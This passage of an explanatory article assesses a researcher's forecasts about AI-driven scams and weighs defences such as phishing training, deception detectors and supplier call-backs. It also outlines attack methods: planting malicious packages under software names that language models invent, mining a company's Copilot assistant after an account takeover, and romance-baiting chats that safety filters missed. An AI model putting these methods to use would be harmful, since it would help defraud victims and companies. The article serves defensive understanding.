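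The interviews make the FBI's conclusion more plausible. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, largely to Southeast Asian gangs that use forced labour. All 34 insiders reported daily use of ChatGPT in operations of this kind. If only half of that money went to scammers who used a language model at some point, their share would be $3.6 billion, about four times the FBI's figure for all AI-related crime.

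Even that larger number would not measure the harm AI adds, because some of the workers who translate with ChatGPT would otherwise have stolen the same money using an ordinary translation program.

### A surge in attacks

Hutchens made most of his forecasts in early 2024. In a CyberArk interview published on 17 April that year, he predicted "a dramatic surge in the volume and frequency of attacks", because AI would let people with no experience carry them out and could sometimes run them without human involvement.

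Reports of online crime have risen since then. According to Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026), the FBI received 859,532 complaints in 2024 and 1,008,597 in 2025, an increase of 17%. Reported losses rose by 26% over the same year.

The longer record makes it hard to attribute the increase to AI. Losses reported to the FBI grew from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT was released only at the end of 2022. Losses then took three years to double again, so they grew faster before ChatGPT's release than after it.

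Complaints are also a poor measure of Hutchens's forecast, which was about the number of attempts. Most people who ignore a scam message never report it, so attempts could have multiplied while complaints rose by 17%. The forecast was right about the direction, but these figures do not show that the rise was dramatic or that AI caused it.

### Voice and video

In the same interview, Hutchens said that "almost anybody could be fooled" by generated media before long. He thought fake voices were nearly indistinguishable from real ones and that video would soon catch up. His main example was a fraud in Hong Kong, in which an employee joined a video call with several apparent colleagues and was told to send about $25 million to various bank accounts. He said that everyone else on the call was a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a real person.

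The fake colleagues in this story did not talk with the employee, though a listener could easily conclude that they had, because Hutchens told it to CyberArk just after warning that people may find themselves in conversation with a machine. According to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024), senior police officer Baron Chan said that the scammers had recorded the videos in advance and that the videos involved no dialogue with the victim. The Hong Kong Government repeated in June 2024 that the meeting was a recording.

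The fraud began with a phishing email from someone posing as the chief financial officer of the company's UK head office. According to The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*, the fake officer gave instructions during the video conference and then left in a hurry. The employee made 15 transfers within a week. The scammers also contacted staff by email, WhatsApp and one-to-one video calls to make the story more believable.

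The case shows that fake video can make a pretext much more convincing. It is weak evidence for Hutchens's argument about scale, because the scammers prepared their recordings to impersonate particular people at one company. With HK$200 million at stake, weeks of human labour on a single target would have been worthwhile.

Scammers do use live deception. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that gangs routinely use face-swapping software in short video calls, so that a doubtful victim can "see" the person they have been writing to. A human worker still does the talking. The FBI recorded more than $5 million in losses in 2025 from "distress" scams, in which criminals may clone a relative's voice and pretend the relative is in trouble.

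Hutchens was therefore broadly right about the technology. Whether it could fool almost anybody is harder to test, because a good imitation can still fail. In 2024, criminals used a cloned voice and YouTube footage to impersonate the head of the advertising company WPP, but the attempt failed, according to SecurityWeek. In the voice-phishing survey described earlier, most listeners said they would not comply with even the most effective call.

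### Questioning the company's own assistant

Hutchens's third forecast is about what intruders will do after taking over an employee's account. Many companies now give their staff Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that can find and summarize internal documents. Hutchens told CyberArk that intruders would first check whether the account had access to Copilot, then start asking it questions. A ransomware gang, which locks a company's files and demands payment to unlock them, would ask about backups, while someone planning a fraudulent transfer would ask how the company makes payments.

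His reasoning is sound. An intruder can use Copilot to quickly find documents that the account already had permission to open. This would be particularly useful for business email compromise, since a scammer who knows a company's suppliers and payment routine can invent a much better pretext.

The scam cases above are not evidence for or against this forecast. An intruder's questions to Copilot would leave traces with the company and Microsoft, where neither OpenAI's scam investigators nor romance scam victims would see them. Hutchens therefore wants companies to monitor these conversations.

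### Autonomous attackers

Around early 2024, Hutchens said on Barcode that GPT-4 could already break into computers about as well as a competent beginner using other people's tools. He thought fully autonomous attackers as capable as state-backed hacking groups were a real possibility in "two to three years' time", or by about early 2027.

At the start of 2026, Carl Froggett of the security company Deep Instinct told SecurityWeek that language models were already working independently on separate stages of attacks, but that no single system yet directed them all. His opinion is nearly a year old and is too little evidence to confirm or refute the forecast.

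Hutchens has underestimated the pace of AI before. He told CyberArk that when he built his dating-site bots, he expected machines to master social conversation eventually, but not within ten years.

### His later statements

Hutchens's more recent public appearances suggest that his concerns have widened but that he has not abandoned his argument. The notes for *Slop Squatting with Justin “Hutch” Hutchens*, an episode of the podcast CYBR.HAK.CAST recorded after his early 2024 forecasts, still list automated social engineering among its subjects.

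The "slop squatting" of the title relies on language models sometimes recommending software packages that do not exist. An attacker can publish a harmful package under one of these invented names and wait for a programmer to install it on a model's advice. The attacker does not need to hold a conversation or build rapport, because the programmer already trusts the model.

The CYBR.HAK.CAST notes also link to an article called "Living off the AI". The title recalls Hutchens's forecast about Copilot, which he described in 2024 as a new form of "living off the land", hackers' term for attacking a company with its own tools. His book covered technical attacks by AI as well as manipulation, so these subjects extend his earlier position. The notes contain no new dates or success rates for automated social engineering, and no correction to his account of the Hong Kong fraud.

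## The defences Hutchens proposes and how well they work

Hutchens told CyberArk that the familiar signs of a scam, such as bad spelling and grammar, have disappeared now that criminals can use language models. He wants companies to update their awareness training, which teaches staff to recognise and report manipulation. He also wants them to get basic security right and use language models for defence. He says individuals should lock their credit and be wary of strangers.

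Most of the defences Hutchens proposes are sensible, but a large trial found that conventional training does very little. In his interviews with CyberArk, Barcode and ITSPmagazine, he also doesn't mention phoning the supplier on a number the company already has, which is one of the simplest protections against payment fraud.

### Teaching people what to look for

Hutchens complains that many companies run only basic phishing tests, and that others just have staff click through a yearly course for a certificate. He would teach people to ask what a message is meant to achieve and whether they trust its origin, and to know that a machine may be conducting a whole chat or phone call. He told ITSPmagazine that most people understand that an email may be fraudulent, but not that a personable stranger they talk to at length could be a program. He thinks people should keep that possibility in mind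 but needn't assume that every stranger is a machine.

Hutchens's book also lists distorted text and deformed hands as signs of fake media, according to Freedman's review. The position he gave CyberArk in April 2024 is a better guide. He said the best image generators had largely stopped making such mistakes, and that any flaw people relied on then might be gone within a year.

Some of the best evidence on workplace training comes from an eight-month randomised experiment at UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organisation in California. Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees (*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, 2025). They examined the yearly course and "embedded" training, which people receive immediately after failing a simulated phishing test.

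Employees who had recently taken the yearly course were not significantly less likely to fail a test. If the course worked and people gradually forgot it, those who had just taken it should have done better. Witts, in *Phishing Training Falls Short*, reports that training reduced failures by only 1.7% overall, which is at most 17 fewer failures for every 1,000 test emails.

An improvement of that size would do little to stop an automated attacker, because one click may be enough. Suppose 10% of untrained staff click, as they did on the machine's personalised emails in the German university experiment. With training, 100 emails to one company would get about eight clicks instead of ten.

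The results are poor partly because people ignore the material. Dameff and Mirian (2025), two of the San Diego researchers, told a security conference in *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting* that people do not spend time on training. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a large study of one company's employees, also found that staff rarely read the embedded training, because they lacked time or did not think it useful. The practice still helped, but only because it regularly reminded them of the threat. Even the most susceptible employees lacked attention more than knowledge, so forcing them to take the training did not help.

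Researchers have not settled how well phishing training works. *Does Phishing Training Work?* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) describes earlier results as mixed, and *Beyond the Click* (Dawkins and Haney, 2026) still calls the value of simulated phishing "hotly-debated".

These studies tested the conventional training that Hutchens criticises. They support his complaint and are a good reason not to rely on training, but they do not show that his version would fail. However, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* found that the content of the training made little difference. This is a difficulty for Hutchens, who mainly wants to change the content, because employees who close a page about suspicious links will probably close one about chatbots too.

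A 2017 experiment by Jensen, Dinger, Wright and Thatcher is more encouraging. According to the summary in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), they gave one group further rules for spotting phishing, a second group "mindfulness" training, which teaches people to pause and think about what a message asks them to do, and a third group no training. Ten days later, a simulated phishing attack asked for their university login details. The mindfulness group was less susceptible than either of the others.

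Hutchens's two questions also require people to stop and think, so this experiment comes closest of these to testing his advice. But a habit that lasts ten days may not last through a busy year.

All of this research used email, so it is a poor guide to how trained staff would handle a phone call or a week of friendly messages, the attacks that worry Hutchens most. Knowing that a machine might be at the other end may not be enough to protect someone. The participant in Gressel and colleagues' experiment who asked about AI believed the denial.

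### Basic security and help from language models

Because Hutchens expects many more attacks, he wants companies to focus on basic security, such as configuring systems securely. He argues that major breaches often happen because a company overlooked something simple, not because the attackers had a new technique. The Center for Internet Security's *Why the old phishing training is obsolete after deepfake attacks* (2026) also recommends basic safeguards, along with stronger checks on who is making a request.

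Good basic security limits what a criminal gains by manipulating someone. A stolen password is less useful if the account also requires a second proof of identity and can open only a few files. But as the first step of Hutchens's own argument implies, no such measure can stop an employee authorised to make payments from paying the wrong person.

Hutchens also wants defenders to use language models to cope with the volume of attacks. He described several uses to Barcode. A model can read through conversations on criminal forums and pick out what matters to a particular company, which used to take analysts a lot of time. It can also summarize security alerts. He had seen one company use a model to turn descriptions of past incidents into automated response plans.

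In his 2023 interview with ITSPmagazine, Hutchens said that models summarise security events well because the input already contains the facts. When a model has to judge what is true or what to do, he wants a person to check its output, since even an error rate of 1% or 2% is a serious risk. He gives no figures for how many attacks these defences would stop. Automated summaries should help a security team get through more alerts, but a persuasive phone call may not set off an alert.

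His most original suggestion follows from his forecast about Copilot. He proposes having a language model review the questions staff ask Copilot, since a suspicious pattern might reveal an intruder early.

An accounts clerk and a thief may ask the same question about how the company approves payments, so the monitoring model would have to check whether the question fits the person's job and what other questions were sent from the account. Monitoring could limit the damage from a stolen account, but it comes too late to prevent the manipulation that gave the criminal access.

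### Detecting AI-written text and detecting bad intentions

Hutchens doubts that software can reliably tell whether a machine wrote something. He told ITSPmagazine in 2023 that a detector called ZeroGPT had rated the US Constitution as almost certainly written by AI. He had also noticed that such detectors were more likely to flag the work of skilled writers and to misclassify factual prose as machine-written. He argues that because language models learn from human writing, no clear line separates their output from it.

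He was right to be doubtful, and even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not reliably identify social engineering. It would flag both scam workers who use ChatGPT to polish their messages and honest employees who do the same when writing in a second language, and it would miss a fraud that a person had written without help.

Asking whether a message is trying to deceive someone is more useful. Heiding and colleagues tested this in their 2024 study of automated spear phishing by having language models classify emails. One model flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms on a small set of legitimate ones.

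The detection rate is impressive for a model from 2024. The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence because the test included so few legitimate emails. A perfect score on 20 legitimate emails, for example, would be compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 14%. A filter with that rate would be unusable in an office where most email is legitimate.

Gressel and colleagues got the opposite result when they ran romance-baiting conversations through safety filters, which flagged none of them. A phishing email has to contain its request, so a model can detect what the sender wants, but a romance-baiting chat may contain no request for weeks. Each friendly message is harmless by itself and could have come from an affectionate partner. By the time a suspicious request appears, the victim already trusts the sender.

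The two results can't be compared directly, because Heiding and colleagues asked a model to look for phishing, while developers build safety filters mainly to catch openly harmful content. A model that read the whole conversation and looked for fraud might do better. It would still need access to the messages, and an employer's software can't normally read what an employee writes to a new friend on WhatsApp.

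Hutchens proposes verifying where content came from instead of guessing whether it is fake. Some companies already add digital watermarks to AI-generated images, but he points out that people can easily remove them. He wants every camera and editing program to digitally sign what it produces, with trusted authorities vouching for the signatures, much as they now do for websites. He admits that nearly everyone would have to take part, and that people might extract the signing key from a phone and misuse it. Another limitation is that a signature could show which device recorded a video but not whether the person in it is telling the truth.

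### Detection during the conversation

Several companies now sell software that looks for deception during live conversations. Townsend (2026), in *Social Engineering Detection Moves Into the Live Conversation*, attributes the demand partly to the failure of awareness training, which companies still spend heavily on despite little evidence that it works against social engineering.

Some of the new tools look for signs of a synthetic voice. *Hydaway introduces real-time enterprise audio deepfake detection* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a system that analyses clues such as the rhythm and frequencies of speech. *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations* (McConvey, 2026) reports that Netarx, Onecom and Pindrop have added continuous checks for fraud and AI agents.

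Synthetic speech detectors have much the same weakness as detectors of AI-written text. They can expose a cloned voice, which is useful when a caller claims to be the finance director. But they would miss a human scammer, and they might flag an honest customer whose AI assistant was making the call.

Humanix, another supplier, comes closer to detecting intent. Its representative told TechNadu's *The Same Traits That Make AI More Human* that its software monitors calls, chats, emails and support tickets, and checks both what people say and whether staff have followed the required procedure before they complete a sensitive action. The second check is promising because it does not require the software to recognise a lie. If a help-desk worker is about to reset a password without confirming the caller's identity, the software can flag the missed step even when the caller sounds genuine.

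These accounts explain what the products look for but give no evidence of how often they are right. A convincing test would have to be run by someone other than the seller and count false alarms as well as missed scams. Suppose a help desk takes 10,000 calls a month and one is fraudulent. A tool that wrongly flagged 1% of honest calls would produce about 100 false alarms a month, and staff would soon learn to ignore it.

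### Credit, voices and faces

Hutchens recommends that individuals lock their credit with each of the credit bureaus, the companies that keep records of people's borrowing. Nobody can then open a new line of credit in a person's name unless that person unlocks the record with further proof of identity. He thinks keeping a Social Security number secret is unrealistic, because some company that holds it will eventually have a breach.

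This is good advice, and it would make the Social Security scam that he built with GPT-4 much less valuable. It does not protect people whom a criminal persuades to send their own money, as in romance-baiting scams, because those victims use their own accounts and pass every identity check as themselves.

Hutchens does not answer calls from numbers he doesn't recognise, and he assumes the worst of any email from an unfamiliar source. He told ITSPmagazine he regrets that people who trust only those they already know will miss chances to meet others. This caution also offers less protection when the caller appears to be someone familiar.

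Hutchens distrusts voices and faces as proof of identity. He told CyberArk that security specialists have long regarded physical features as the most reliable proof because passwords and tokens are easier to steal. In 2024 he expected AI to defeat voice recognition very soon and thought facial recognition could follow. He offered no replacement, saying only that the industry would need "creative solutions".

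Fake voices and faces have since become a common problem for large organisations. *Stop training staff to spot the fake* (Heaton, 2026) reports a survey of 297 senior security leaders by the research company Gartner. In the previous 12 months, 41% had seen at least one social engineering incident involving fake audio on a call with staff, and 36% had seen one on a video call. The survey counts organisations that noticed at least one incident, so it doesn't measure how often the attempts succeeded or how many went unnoticed. Gartner advised organisations to stop teaching people to spot fakes and to make verification a normal part of any important request.

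### A supplier's new bank details

A request to change bank details shows the difference between these approaches. Suppose an accounts clerk gets an email from a familiar supplier saying that criminals have compromised its bank account and asking the clerk to pay Friday's invoice into a new one. Hutchens gave this pretext to one of his three GPT-4 systems.

The clerk will learn nothing from the message's spelling. Hutchens's first question, what the message is meant to achieve, is much more useful. This message is meant to redirect money, which is reason enough for the clerk to stop, however friendly it sounds.

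Hutchens's second question, whether the clerk trusts the message's origin, helps if the sender's address is slightly wrong. It fails if the criminal has broken into the supplier's real email account, because the message then comes from the right address and may quote the right invoice number. The clerk could reply with questions, but a language model can keep answering them. If the clerk asks to talk, the criminal can use a cloned voice.

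Finding out whether a machine is writing the replies would not show the clerk whether the sender is honest, since a human sender can be a thief and an honest supplier may use a chatbot.

In a call-back, the clerk leaves the conversation and phones the supplier on a number recorded before the request arrived. If the request is false, the supplier will say so. Hoxhunt's *8 Social Engineering Defense Strategies for 2026 (with Dr. Jessica Barker)* recommends call-backs for sensitive requests and having two people verify any change of bank details.

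A call-back works whether or not the clerk suspects anything, so a more convincing model does not weaken it. It also removes much of automation's advantage. A criminal can send the same request to thousands of companies at almost no cost, but to pass this check he would have to control the phone line of every supplier he impersonated.

The check can still fail if the clerk takes the number from the fraudulent email or skips the call because the request seems urgent. It can also fail if an intruder has already changed the number in the company's records. Hoxhunt sells security training, and its list is advice rather than the result of a trial. Still, the reasoning is strong, and a phone call takes only a few minutes. In the Hong Kong fraud, one call to the real finance chief on a known number could have exposed the deception.

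Hutchens does not mention call-backs in his interviews with CyberArk, Barcode or ITSPmagazine. His question about a message's origin has a similar purpose, but he leaves the employee to judge the answer. A company that requires a call before every change of bank details does not rely on that judgement.

Call-backs help less against romance-baiting scams because the victim has no older record of the other person to consult. The victim could still check the investment platform with a financial regulator before sending money.

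### The attackers' advantage

Hutchens is pessimistic about defenders' chances overall. On Barcode, he praised their use of AI but concluded that "attackers are always going to have the edge." A defender has to protect every possible way in, because an attacker needs only one.

This reasoning fits break-ins better than payment fraud. A company can't supervise every conversation its employees have, but its money leaves through a small number of accounts, and it can require the same check on payments from all of them. A criminal who fools an employee must still get past that check.

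Hutchens has sounded more hopeful about regulation in some places than in others. According to E-International Relations, his book ends by considering how regulation and safeguards could bring AI under control. Its last chapter, which O'Reilly's *The Quest for Resolution* reproduces in part, urges society to act before its negligence becomes "our own undoing". He told ITSPmagazine that countries need to work together on these risks.

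Hutchens would like governments to regulate AI, but he said on Barcode that he had very little faith that they would. Neither the United States nor China will accept serious limits, because each fears that slowing down would let the other pull ahead. He puts more hope in the people who build AI, though he admits that he can't tell how much of their companies' safety work is genuine.

His doubts are mostly about restraining AI development, which may well require rival countries to agree. Governments can act against fraud without such an agreement. For example, they could require banks to check that the name on an account matches the person or company the customer means to pay. That might stop the payment to the false supplier even if the clerk believed the email.
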